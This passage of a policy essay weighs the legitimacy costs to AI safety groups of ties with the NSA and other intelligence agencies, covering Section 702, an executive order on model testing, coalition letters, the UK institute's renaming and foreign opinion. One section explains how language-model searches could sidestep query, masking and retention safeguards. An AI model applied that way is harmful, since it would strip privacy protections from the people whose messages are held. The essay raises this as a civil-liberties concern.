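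The last step connects the argument to the AI safety field, and it holds for some ties better than others. Receiving a threat briefing doesn't require a company to give the NSA a model, but joining the federal testing framework gives the agency one for up to 30 days. Guariglia objected that nothing in the executive order stops the NSA from using this time to find software flaws and keep them secret. That is a fair complaint about hacking, but to read Americans' messages at scale, an agency needs a model installed on its own classified network, probably for years.

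Agencies can already buy AI from companies. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks. A safety institute that helps the NSA test models for hacking ability adds little to this. As with the security gain, a tie's effect on surveillance should be judged by comparing what would happen with the tie and without it. Most of the ties in question would probably add very little surveillance. The increase could be larger if a company accepts a security partnership under Trump's June memorandum and the talks turn to sales.

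Defenders of Section 702 dispute that the agencies are dangerous. Klein (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January, said there had been no documented case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades. He described the improper searches as unintentional failures to comply and said Congress had since addressed them with dozens of reforms. But the argument from labour cost doesn't depend on bad intentions. If well-meaning agents made hundreds of thousands of improper searches by hand, faster tools could let them make many more.

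### How language models change the searches

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center published two analyses in July 2026 of how the existing rules could fail. One, a *Just Security* article on commercial data, starts with a gap in the law. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to much shorter periods. The government maintains that the rule does not apply when it buys similar records from a data broker. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

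Older software can already combine such purchases, but it typically needs a shared identifier, such as a phone number that appears in both a location file and a shopping file. A language model can also use what someone wrote and how they wrote it, so it may identify a person from a file that contains no name or number. Patel cites studies in which models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews after researchers had removed the identifying details.

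Models also let an analyst start from a belief and find the people who hold it. Patel gives the examples of asking who is likely to join a protest against the immigration agency ICE, or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. Answering either question by hand would take a large staff. The models' answers may also be wrong. In one study she cites, five models overestimated the probability that they were right by 20 to 60 per cent. An analyst who fears blame for missing a threat may act on the answer anyway, and the person named could end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

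*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) discusses data collected under laws such as Section 702, where three of the main protections for Americans were designed on the assumption that a human would read the data.

The best-known rule covers US-person queries and applies when an FBI agent types in an identifier such as Anna's email address. Suppose the agent instead asks a language model which people in the database know most about break-ins at AI companies. The model searches by meaning, finds Anna's emails to Marek and returns her name. Nobody entered an identifier for her, so the system may not record a US-person query. A model can also write and refine its own search terms. According to Patel, it can evade limits on reaching particular Americans "by accessing all Americans' information". The published count of FBI queries could then stay near 7,000 a year while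 the number of Americans whose messages the FBI examined rose.

Masking could fail in a similar way. An official who wants the name behind a label such as "USP1" must ask the agency that wrote the report, and the agency records its decision. But if the report mentions that she is a security engineer in Boston who wrote to a server owner in Tbilisi, a model may be able to work out who she is. The agency would then have no request to refuse, and the yearly statistics on revealed identities would not include her.

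Time limits on storage are the remaining protection. Agencies can store data for only five years unless someone has reviewed it and marked it as potentially useful foreign intelligence. Human analysts never get to much of it. A model could review all of it, and analysts may mark more of it as useful in case the model later finds a connection they missed. The five-year limit would then apply to much less data.

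Patel describes what models make possible, drawing on outside studies and the rules themselves. She does not document an agency using a model in these ways. An agency could program its system to record every American whose messages the model opens, which would restore much of the query rule's protection. The government has not disclosed whether it has adopted technical safeguards. Some supporters of the law are also concerned. *Claude and the Constitution*, written by former officials and published by Just Security, calls Section 702 indispensable but still urges Congress to ask how the agencies use AI with it.

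Patel wants Congress to make the agencies disclose how their models perform and demonstrate that the rules on queries, masking and storage still work. AI safety researchers have relevant skills for this. A nonprofit that tests whether a model can break into a server could also test whether it can identify the person masked as "USP1", using invented reports and no secret data. Offering to do this would give the civil-liberties groups something they need, and it would use a tie between testers and agencies for a purpose those groups could support.

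### The coalition letters of 2026

Civil-liberties groups and AI safety groups have already worked together on this subject. Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026) lists the signatories of a 19 March letter. They include the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, and Encode AI, the renamed group that sponsored both California bills. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a shorter letter on AI and Section 702, dated 18 June.

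| Letter | Signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March, to Congress | 133 groups, including four of the five civil-liberties groups and three that work on AI safety | No renewal until Congress bans agencies from buying Americans' data without a court order |
| 18 June, to the House Judiciary and Intelligence committees | 14 groups, including the Brennan Center, CDT, EPIC and Americans for Responsible Innovation | A warrant for searches of Americans' communications, and an end to the purchases |
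| 12 November, to the leaders of both parties | Demand Progress and 26 others, including the ACLU, EFF, CDT and the Brennan Center | No renewal inside the defence bill or any other must-pass bill |
| November, to Democratic leaders | 80 groups, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Project On Government Oversight | Limits on location data, on spying by agencies such as ICE, and on data purchases |

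The letter of 12 November gives AI as a reason for urgency. Its signatories wrote that AI tools make it cheaper and easier than ever to analyse Americans' data and reveal their "habits, associations, and beliefs" (quoted in Common Dreams). They appealed to conservatives by mentioning surveillance of political campaigns, and to progressives by mentioning the current administration's powers. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), signatory Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute complained of backroom deals at a time of growing worry about executive power. EFF repeated the demand eight days later in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026).

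The 80 groups asked for more because they consider Section 702 only part of the problem. Don Bell of the Project On Government Oversight told Mother Jones that buying personal data is like a police officer paying a landlord to let him into a flat instead of getting a warrant. The groups also want federal rules for data gathered by Flock cameras, which record passing cars. Several cities voted in November to remove or restrict the cameras.

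An AI safety group could therefore do itself real harm by lobbying for renewal without a warrant requirement, even if it did so only because it valued the NSA's warnings. It would be opposing these civil-liberties groups on the vote they care about most, when they expect the new Congress to give them more influence. Accepting a briefing from the NSA and saying nothing about renewal would probably do it much less harm.

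### Distrust on the right

Conservative critics of the agencies often call them the "deep state", meaning officials who hold power regardless of who wins elections. In The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the engineer Stephen Pimentel applies the phrase to Executive Order 14409. He accepts that the cyber threats are real and is willing to assume that the agencies are competent and act in good faith. He objects that the order moves judgement about AI from NIST, which works openly, to the NSA and other security bodies, which keep their tests and thresholds secret. He also expects the benefits to go to the large AI companies and their chosen partners, because a rural hospital has no staff cleared to read classified advice.

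A warrant requirement would not resolve Pimentel's complaint. He objects to secret government by experts, and would presumably object just as much if the NSA never read an American's email. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* makes a similar criticism from a less partisan position. It notes that the order requires no public criteria or unclassified summary of results, and has no binding privacy or civil-rights requirements. Publishing an unclassified summary would partly address both criticisms, and a safety group could ask for one without breaking with the NSA.

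One essay does not show how many conservatives agree, and Republicans supplied most of the votes for renewing Section 702. But a minority of one party can block a bill when the parties are closely matched, as 19 House Republicans helped to do in June. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, has also proposed requiring federal law enforcement to have probable cause before reading Americans' private digital data. His bill has been in committee since April.

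### The position of Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington group that lobbies for safeguards on AI. In 2024 it urged Congress to make the civilian testing institute permanent. ARI's August 2026 paper *Security Without a Blank Check*, by its analyst Allie Maloney, supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill that would renew Section 702 but require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications.

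Maloney argues that the agencies would lose little. If they have good reason to think an American is involved in a threat, they can likely show a judge probable cause, and the bill lets them search first in an emergency. She also cites the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the main official watchdog, which reported in 2023 that the agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. The searches of foreigners' messages that produce most warnings about foreign hackers would continue.

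For AI companies, the main problem with a warrant requirement is that it could block searches made to protect victims. The FBI may search for an American AI company's name to find out whether hackers have discussed it, but it cannot show probable cause against a company that has done nothing wrong. The theft of model weights also does not obviously count as an emergency that threatens life. The warrant amendment that tied in the House in 2024 exempted searches made with the person's consent, which would solve much of this problem because an AI company could consent in advance. A safety group that supports a warrant requirement should check that the final bill has such an exemption.

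ARI's position seems to have kept the civil-liberties groups on its side, since it signed the June letter with EPIC, CDT and the Brennan Center. There is no public sign that ARI has lost support from the agencies or their backers in Congress, but it is a lobbying group with no known agreement with an intelligence agency, so it had little to lose with them. A better test would be a nonprofit that took the same position while relying on the NSA for threat data, but none appears to have done so.

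ARI's risk would depend on whom it offended. Himes and Clayton both want Section 702 renewed, but a group that accepts the programme and disputes one kind of search is still close to the mainstream of Congress, where half of the voting House members supported a warrant in 2024. The present administration is less predictable. The Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic after the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance, though Anthropic was withholding a product and ARI is only asking for a law. A nonprofit can probably argue for a warrant and keep both partners, but a company with government contracts or export licences would face a greater risk.

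### Whom the critics blame

Civil-liberties groups criticise AI surveillance at length, but very little of that criticism concerns the AI safety field. The coalition letters address Congress and accuse the agencies. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* criticises the Pentagon for wanting to analyse bulk data on Americans, and reports that Anthropic insisted on safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* concentrates on the Pentagon and OpenAI. Pimentel blames the government and the large developers. None of them faults an AI safety nonprofit or a safety researcher for working with an intelligence agency. The closest case is Snowden's attack on OpenAI for appointing Nakasone.

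On the public evidence, AI safety has lost little legitimacy with these groups so far. The March letter is even evidence against such a loss, because the coalition let three AI safety groups join nine months ago despite their field's association with government testing. But that was before the June order. ARI signed the June letter 16 days after the order, which is too soon to show how the groups will treat the field now that the NSA sets the threshold.

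AI safety groups may also have escaped blame because critics have had nothing specific to attack, as no prominent AI safety nonprofit has announced a formal partnership with the NSA, and because the Pentagon and OpenAI are larger targets. Some losses would go unreported, since a campaigner who decides not to invite an AI safety group to sign a letter has no reason to announce it. The renewal fight should provide better evidence before the surveillance court's certification expires on 17 March 2027, because the organisers will be collecting signatures again and anyone can compare the new lists with those of March and June.

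## Judging the cost among AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers study how AI systems already in use harm people, such as through discrimination, worse working conditions, surveillance and decisions that nobody can appeal. In a typical study, they might test whether hiring software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Many work at universities, and others work at the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute in the United States, or at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. They share the civil-liberties groups' dislike of surveillance, but many distrusted the AI safety field well before the NSA had any part in testing models.

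The older dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers is mostly about attention and money, and it doesn't involve intelligence agencies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise the ethics side's complaint as the "distraction argument": work on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, funding and publicity away from harms already happening, mostly to marginalised people. The safety side complains that calls for justice or inclusion often give engineers nothing definite to build. AI safety's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives great weight to the long-term future, added a philosophical quarrel.

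### The safety revisionism argument

The AI Now Institute extended the dispute to national security in April 2025. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have helped military AI go ahead under weaker standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet.

Khlaaf and Myers West start by asking who decides how much danger is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, helped pioneer formal risk analysis. He thought experts should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. No public body has set a comparable limit for AI, so Khlaaf and Myers West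 think technologists have taken over a decision that belongs to the public.

"Safety revisionism" is their name for the technologists' next step, keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while loosening its meaning. To an engineer, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers set the limit on failures before they make the case. For example, an emergency valve rated at safety integrity level 3 may fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the safety case has to show that the valve is that reliable. Google DeepMind's framework for frontier models reverses this order and bases a target on the safety case. Other proposals aim to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or specifying how improbable such a catastrophe has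 to be.

In the military part of their argument, Khlaaf and Myers West object to replacing specific tests with general ones. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. By the same reasoning, a model's high score on general puzzles doesn't show that it can translate intercepted phone calls well enough for an army to choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West say Israel used such models on intercepted communications in Gaza despite evidence of their poor accuracy in Arabic. They also criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that worked on how to evaluate generative AI for defence, for testing general capabilities, and say Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same. They think talk of an arms race with China and of threats to humanity's existence made these weaker tests look acceptable.

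The part about vocabulary is well supported, because anyone can compare the engineering standards with the companies' published frameworks. The evidence that safety-minded companies sought military work is also stronger now than it was in 2025. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, had "worked proactively" to supply its models to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and had been the first frontier company on the government's classified networks.

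The claim that all this lowered military standards is an interpretation. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify a weapon or targeting system that an official approved because of a company's safety case, or a threshold that the Pentagon relaxed on the advice of an AI safety nonprofit. They cite opinion articles on the arms race that Amodei and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, each co-wrote, but someone can want the United States to stay ahead of China and still want strict tests. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat companies and safety organisations as one group of "AI technologists", though a nonprofit that tests models may have nothing to sell to the Pentagon. When they describe risk limits set by experts as a sign of autocracy, they are applying Starr's political theory, which no measurement could confirm.

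The nuclear comparison works best when a model has a specific use. A reactor has one purpose and an operator who wants it to run safely. But when a criminal asks a public chatbot for help with a nerve agent, there is no approved use whose failure rate an engineer could calculate, so testers have little choice but to test what the model can do. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such tests can be constructive if designed systematically, but deny that they show a system is safe.

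Their argument therefore has little force against a company that accepts the NSA's warnings about hackers, but much more against an institute whose test results help clear a model for choosing targets or analysing intelligence. It also applies in part to Executive Order 14409, signed 14 months later, under which the NSA Director sets a secret threshold for dangerous cyber capability. Passing that threshold does not certify a model for military use, but the public has no part in setting it.

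### The renaming of the British institute

Two months before that paper, on 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute in 2023, had promised that it would research "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The UK government's announcement of the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

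The announcement openly named the institute's security partners: the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and "the national security community", including GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

It is less clear how much work on bias the institute gave up. Kyle said that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, added that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". If that is right, the government mostly withdrew a promise to work on bias, not existing work. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias through a fairness competition and its work on AI assurance. In the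 same letter, he kept the danger of models acting without human control among the institute's concerns. The institute therefore kept the risk that most worries the AI safety field but not the one that most worries ethics researchers.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope, and cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In a longer version of his comments, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he also called national security "an essential duty of any government" and praised fast action on criminal misuse. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, partly welcomed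 the defence partnership because it might expose the weaknesses of military AI. She feared a superficial check that would give the systems "a clean chit", and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

All three complained about the work the institute would no longer do, and Khlaaf also complained about the quality and independence of its tests. None of them objected to GCHQ's involvement, though their short press comments may have left out such objections.

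Academic criticism since then has gone further. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that dropping civil society's concerns left people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge an institute that ministers had created without legislation. Some people who worry about catastrophe were also unhappy. *Position* (2026) treats the renamings in London and Washington as part of a wider retreat from checking for catastrophic risk before release, though it grants that each change had its own cause. The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office. Its stated mission is now to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, with no mention of security or bias.

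### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the security focus can say that severe misuse is a safety problem on any definition. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and a model that helps someone spread a disease plainly fails it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that malicious use was a growing concern in both AI safety and AI ethics. The British institute's work on AI-made images of child abuse deals with a harm that is already happening to identifiable people. These points justify adding work on misuse, but they don't explain why work on bias had to be dropped.

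Defenders can also argue that testing needs classified knowledge. Kyle's letter comes close to this argument in stating that the institute assesses models' "dual-use scientific capabilities" with the defence laboratory. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent is useful, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that secret for good reason. This is a strong argument for some contact with security bodies, but it applies to only some of the tests. Checking whether a model treats job applicants differently by race, for example, requires no security clearance. Secret tests also worsen the problem behind AI Now's main complaint, because Khlaaf and Myers West already object that corporate secrecy and military classification together keep outsiders from checking the claims.

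The third reply is that the two groups have worked together when a law mattered to both. In November 2025, Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws as part of the yearly defence bill. AI Now, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders. So did Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, two of the AI safety groups that signed the surveillance letter of March 2026. The letter warns of civil-rights violations, cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons in the same sentence.

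AI Now signed the letter only seven months after publishing its attack on AI safety organisations, so even severe public criticism did not rule out cooperation. But signing required little. Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress Don't Ban State AI Laws* reports more than 250 signatories, including Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and none had to endorse the others. Writing a joint bill on model testing would be a much harder test of cooperation, especially if the bill gave the NSA a role.

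### What the AI safety field could lose

Letters of this kind are probably the most valuable thing at risk. Ethics institutes have standing with unions and civil-rights organisations, which can reach members of Congress who have little interest in extreme risks. If AI Now told those allies that a testing bill was a way to get AI into the military faster, some would withhold their support even if they had never quarrelled with an AI safety group.

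Few people work across both AI safety and AI ethics, so losing even a handful would matter. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83 per cent of co-author links joined people in the same field. Just 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. The separation is not complete, since Roytburg and Miller classed about half of the authors with two or more papers as mixed. But when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within one field rose to 91 per cent. A testing institute that loses one of these people over its ties to an intelligence agency may also lose her contacts in the other field. Academics who need to publish have another reason to avoid CAISI, because it has halted publication.

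The AI safety field also loses peer review. It has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, while ethics research has two large ones. They also examined the few papers in which one field seriously discusses the other or combines their concerns. About three-quarters of these papers from each field dealt with what evidence a safety claim needs. Ethics researchers could therefore find real mistakes in safety tests. Khlaaf, for example, wrote a hazard analysis of code-writing models in 2022 with researchers then at OpenAI. If the tests are secret, she can't review them even if she is willing to.

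Critical press coverage is the first harm to appear. Journalists covering an AI institute often ask an ethics researcher for comment, and on the day Britain renamed its institute, The Independent put experts' concern about bias in its headline. Policymakers read such stories, but one bad headline rarely changes what an institute can do.

### Separating old distrust from new

To judge how much of this criticism a tie has caused, it helps to ask whether each complaint would remain if the agency withdrew. The distraction argument would remain, so it is not a legitimacy cost of the tie. Khlaaf's worry about superficial approval of military AI depends largely on the British institute's defence partnership, so it can be attributed to that partnership. However, the institute's partner was a defence laboratory, not an intelligence agency.

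Anger over the loss of the bias remit is harder to attribute, and at most part of it is due to the tie with intelligence agencies. The government presented the loss as part of the turn to security, and people who hear both in one announcement will naturally connect them. But a minister could have dropped bias without GCHQ's help. Britain joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, so a wish to keep in step with Washington explains the change at least as well.

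Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide an approximate baseline for attitudes before Executive Order 14409. They collected 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers up to July 2025, almost a year before the order, and used a language model to classify how each treated the other field, checking 272 by hand. They found that 95.4 per cent barely engaged with the other field, while 26 ethics papers and six safety papers tried outright to discredit it. The usual attitude before the order was thus indifference, and the openly hostile minority had reasons other than the order.

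Their data and code are public, so somebody could classify the papers published since June 2026 in the same way and count how many of the hostile ones mention intelligence agencies. If hostility rose mainly because of papers that mention the agencies, that would be good evidence that the alliance had damaged AI safety's legitimacy among these researchers. The count should also cover blogs and social media, which the original study left out and where researchers are likely to be ruder about each other.

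## Judging the cost among foreign publics and governments

Foreigners have the most direct reason of any audience to object to Section 702, because Congress wrote it to collect their communications, and they have the least say over it. Anna can write to her senator, and an FBI agent has to justify searching for her name, but Marek has neither protection.

Executive Order 14086 lets foreigners complain about American surveillance only if they live in the European Union, Iceland, Norway, Liechtenstein, Britain or Switzerland. Marek lives in Georgia, so he cannot. A German in his position could complain to her own data protection authority, which would forward the complaint to an officer under the Director of National Intelligence, and she could appeal to a special review court. The reviewers would then tell her that they had either found no violation or ordered a remedy, but not which, or whether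 the NSA had ever read her mail.

The AI safety field needs foreign governments for work that Americans cannot do alone. Testers in Kenya or Singapore are better placed to judge whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Swahili or Malay. Common standards would spare companies a separate set of tests in every country. An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would probably need China, which trains its own advanced models. It would probably also need Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies dominate the production of advanced chips and chip-printing machines, respectively. Any of these governments could withhold cooperation without giving a reason.

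### What Pew found after the Snowden disclosures

The best measure of the foreign reaction to Snowden's disclosures is Pew Research Center's *Global Opposition to U.S. Surveillance and Drones* (2014), a survey of 48,643 people in 44 countries conducted between March and June of that year. Majorities in 37 countries thought it unacceptable for the United States to monitor their country's ordinary citizens, including 97 per cent of Greeks and 94 per cent of Brazilians, but 61 per cent of Filipinos and 52 per cent of Nigerians found it acceptable. Most people distinguished between monitoring ordinary citizens and monitoring suspected terrorists, and 70 per cent of Germans approved of monitoring suspected terrorists.

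This opposition did little damage to America's overall image. In the 35 countries that Pew Research Center polled in both 2013 and 2014, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States was 62 per cent both times. But the share who thought the US government respects its own people's personal freedoms fell significantly in 22 of 36 countries. It fell by 25 points in Brazil and 23 in Germany, where the NSA had listened to the leaders' phone calls. Confidence in President Obama fell by 17 points in both countries.

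Pew had no comparison group like the one in the Pakistani vaccination study, so other events may explain some of these falls. The drop was also 20 points or more in Russia, where the dispute over Crimea is a more likely cause than Snowden's disclosures. But the results from Brazil and Germany suggest that people react more strongly to spying on their own country than to surveillance in general. They also suggest that an AI safety institute could keep a good general reputation abroad while losing the specific trust it needs, such as a German regulator's belief that the institute's tests aren't a way to collect German data.

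### Lost cloud sales: the forecasts and the results

Forecasters expected this distrust to cost American technology companies billions of dollars. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, could lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in sales by 2016. The lower figure was based on foreign rivals eventually taking about 10 per cent of the foreign market from them, and the higher one on 20 per cent. The think tank had little evidence beyond a trade association's poll, in which 10 per cent of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion, partly because he expected American customers to leave too. In 2015 Forrester cut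 its estimate to $47 billion.

Sales figures show no loss on that scale. Amazon's cloud business, the largest, grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have grown faster without the disclosures, so market shares are a better test. If many Europeans had left American providers, European providers' share of their home market should have risen, but it fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group.

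Some American companies did lose foreign business. In December 2013, Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth about $4.5 billion. An unnamed official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined the Americans' chances. The German government said in June 2014 that it would end a contract with Verizon. Microsoft tried to keep cautious German customers by offering a separate cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to the data. It stopped accepting new customers in 2018 because demand had shifted to its ordinary cloud, which had more features.

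People may keep buying a product from a company they distrust if the alternatives are worse. This should protect OpenAI more than CAISI, because a foreign institute can quickly stop sending CAISI its test results, while a ministry that stops using an American cloud has to move all its files.

### The Schrems rulings and the present data agreement

Unlike European customers, European judges did impose a cost. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it through PRISM. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections aren't essentially equivalent to its own. To make these transfers, thousands of companies relied on Safe Harbour, a 2000 agreement under which they promised to follow certain privacy principles.

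On 6 October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor agreement because the companies' promises under it did not bind the NSA and Europeans had no legal remedy against American surveillance. The replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the State Department to hear complaints. More than 5,000 companies had joined it by the time the court struck it down too, on 16 July 2020. The court found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

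The court allowed companies to keep using standard privacy contracts, but only if they checked that American law did not defeat the contracts' purpose. Meta kept using them, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion. Meta could do little to fix the problem, because only the American government could change its surveillance law.

The present agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and relies on Executive Order 14086 and its review court. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged it, but the EU's General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court considered the facts as they stood in 2023, so it did not weigh Trump's removal of three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, which left the board without a quorum. A president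 can also revoke an executive order at any time. If the administration replaces Section 702 with surveillance under presidential authority alone, European judges will have another reason to re-examine the agreement.

The direct legal effect on the AI safety field is small. Most test results contain no personal data, so European institutes can share them whatever happens to the Data Privacy Framework. But records of real misuse may include what a named person typed into a chatbot. The framework covers companies that sign up to it, not government bodies such as CAISI, so a European institute would need another legal basis to share those records with CAISI. That basis would be harder to defend if the NSA could also read them.

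### Whom people trust to govern AI

Pew surveyed people in 25 countries about AI in early 2025 (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). People generally preferred their own government as a regulator of AI. A median of 55 per cent trusted it in this role, but the figure ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. Pew asked the same questions of 13,696 people in 12 other countries between February and May 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026).

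| Median share who trust each to regulate AI effectively | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 countries, 2025 | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| 12 mostly middle-income countries, 2026 | 34% | 35% | 43% |

The two rows do not show a trend, because Pew surveyed different countries for each and people in middle-income countries tend to like China more. The later interviews ended three weeks before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, so they cannot show any reaction to the NSA's new role. The Philippines was the only one of the 12 countries where people trusted the United States more than both China and the EU. It was also the country where most people had accepted American monitoring in 2014.

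Trust in American regulation of AI mostly follows people's general opinion of the United States. In Turkey, according to Pew Research Center, 57 per cent of those who viewed the United States favourably trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who did not. Trust also varies with political leaning. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 per cent on the left.

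Foreign opinion of the United States has worsened a great deal. In 2014 the United States was more popular than China in most of the world. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports the reverse. According to WRVO (2026), China was more popular in 25 of 36 countries and territories, and the United States in six. The interviews took place while the United States and Israel were beginning a war against Iran, and WRVO attributes the change partly to tensions between Trump and America's allies. DW's *Only 1 in 10 Europeans see US as an ally* (2026) reports a similar decline in Europe, where the share who see the United States as an ally fell from 16 per cent to 11 per cent in six months. Neither result is evidence about intelligence agencies, but they do mean that an American institute working with the NSA starts with less goodwill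 abroad than it would have had in 2014.

Distrust of how American companies handle personal data is more relevant here. In a Politico poll in six EU countries, 84 per cent did not trust American firms with their data, and 93 per cent did not trust Chinese firms (TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data*, 2026). But the question did not separate government spying from advertising or careless storage. In another poll, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, only 19 per cent of non-Americans said they distrusted American AI models, and most of those still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, just as people keep using cloud services they complain about (The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*).

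Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. An agency that answers to the Pentagon and keeps its threshold secret would have trouble convincing these publics that it is independent.

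### Hickok's argument about NSA certification

Two weeks after Trump signed the order, Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, predicted that "very few foreign governments" would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Regulators of medicines and cars publish their criteria and leave records that courts and independent experts can review. The NSA's benchmark is secret, so a foreign buyer cannot know what test a model passed or how consistently the agency applies it. Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, concluded that the order will undermine the US government's efforts to sell American AI and encourage other countries to look for different suppliers.

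The order lets the NSA label a model as dangerous, but not certify it as fit for foreign governments to use. Foreign buyers will still want to know what the tests found, and they have good reason to doubt that the NSA would tell them everything, since a flaw in software used by a ministry in Jakarta may be useful to the NSA's hackers.

This doubt has precedents. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, and rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. The NSA later asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt two encryption methods it had designed, Simon and Speck. Experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other countries, most of them US allies, suspected that the agency knew how to break the methods, even though it had published the designs.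 Some cited the Snowden documents. ISO's encryption committee rejected both methods in 2018.

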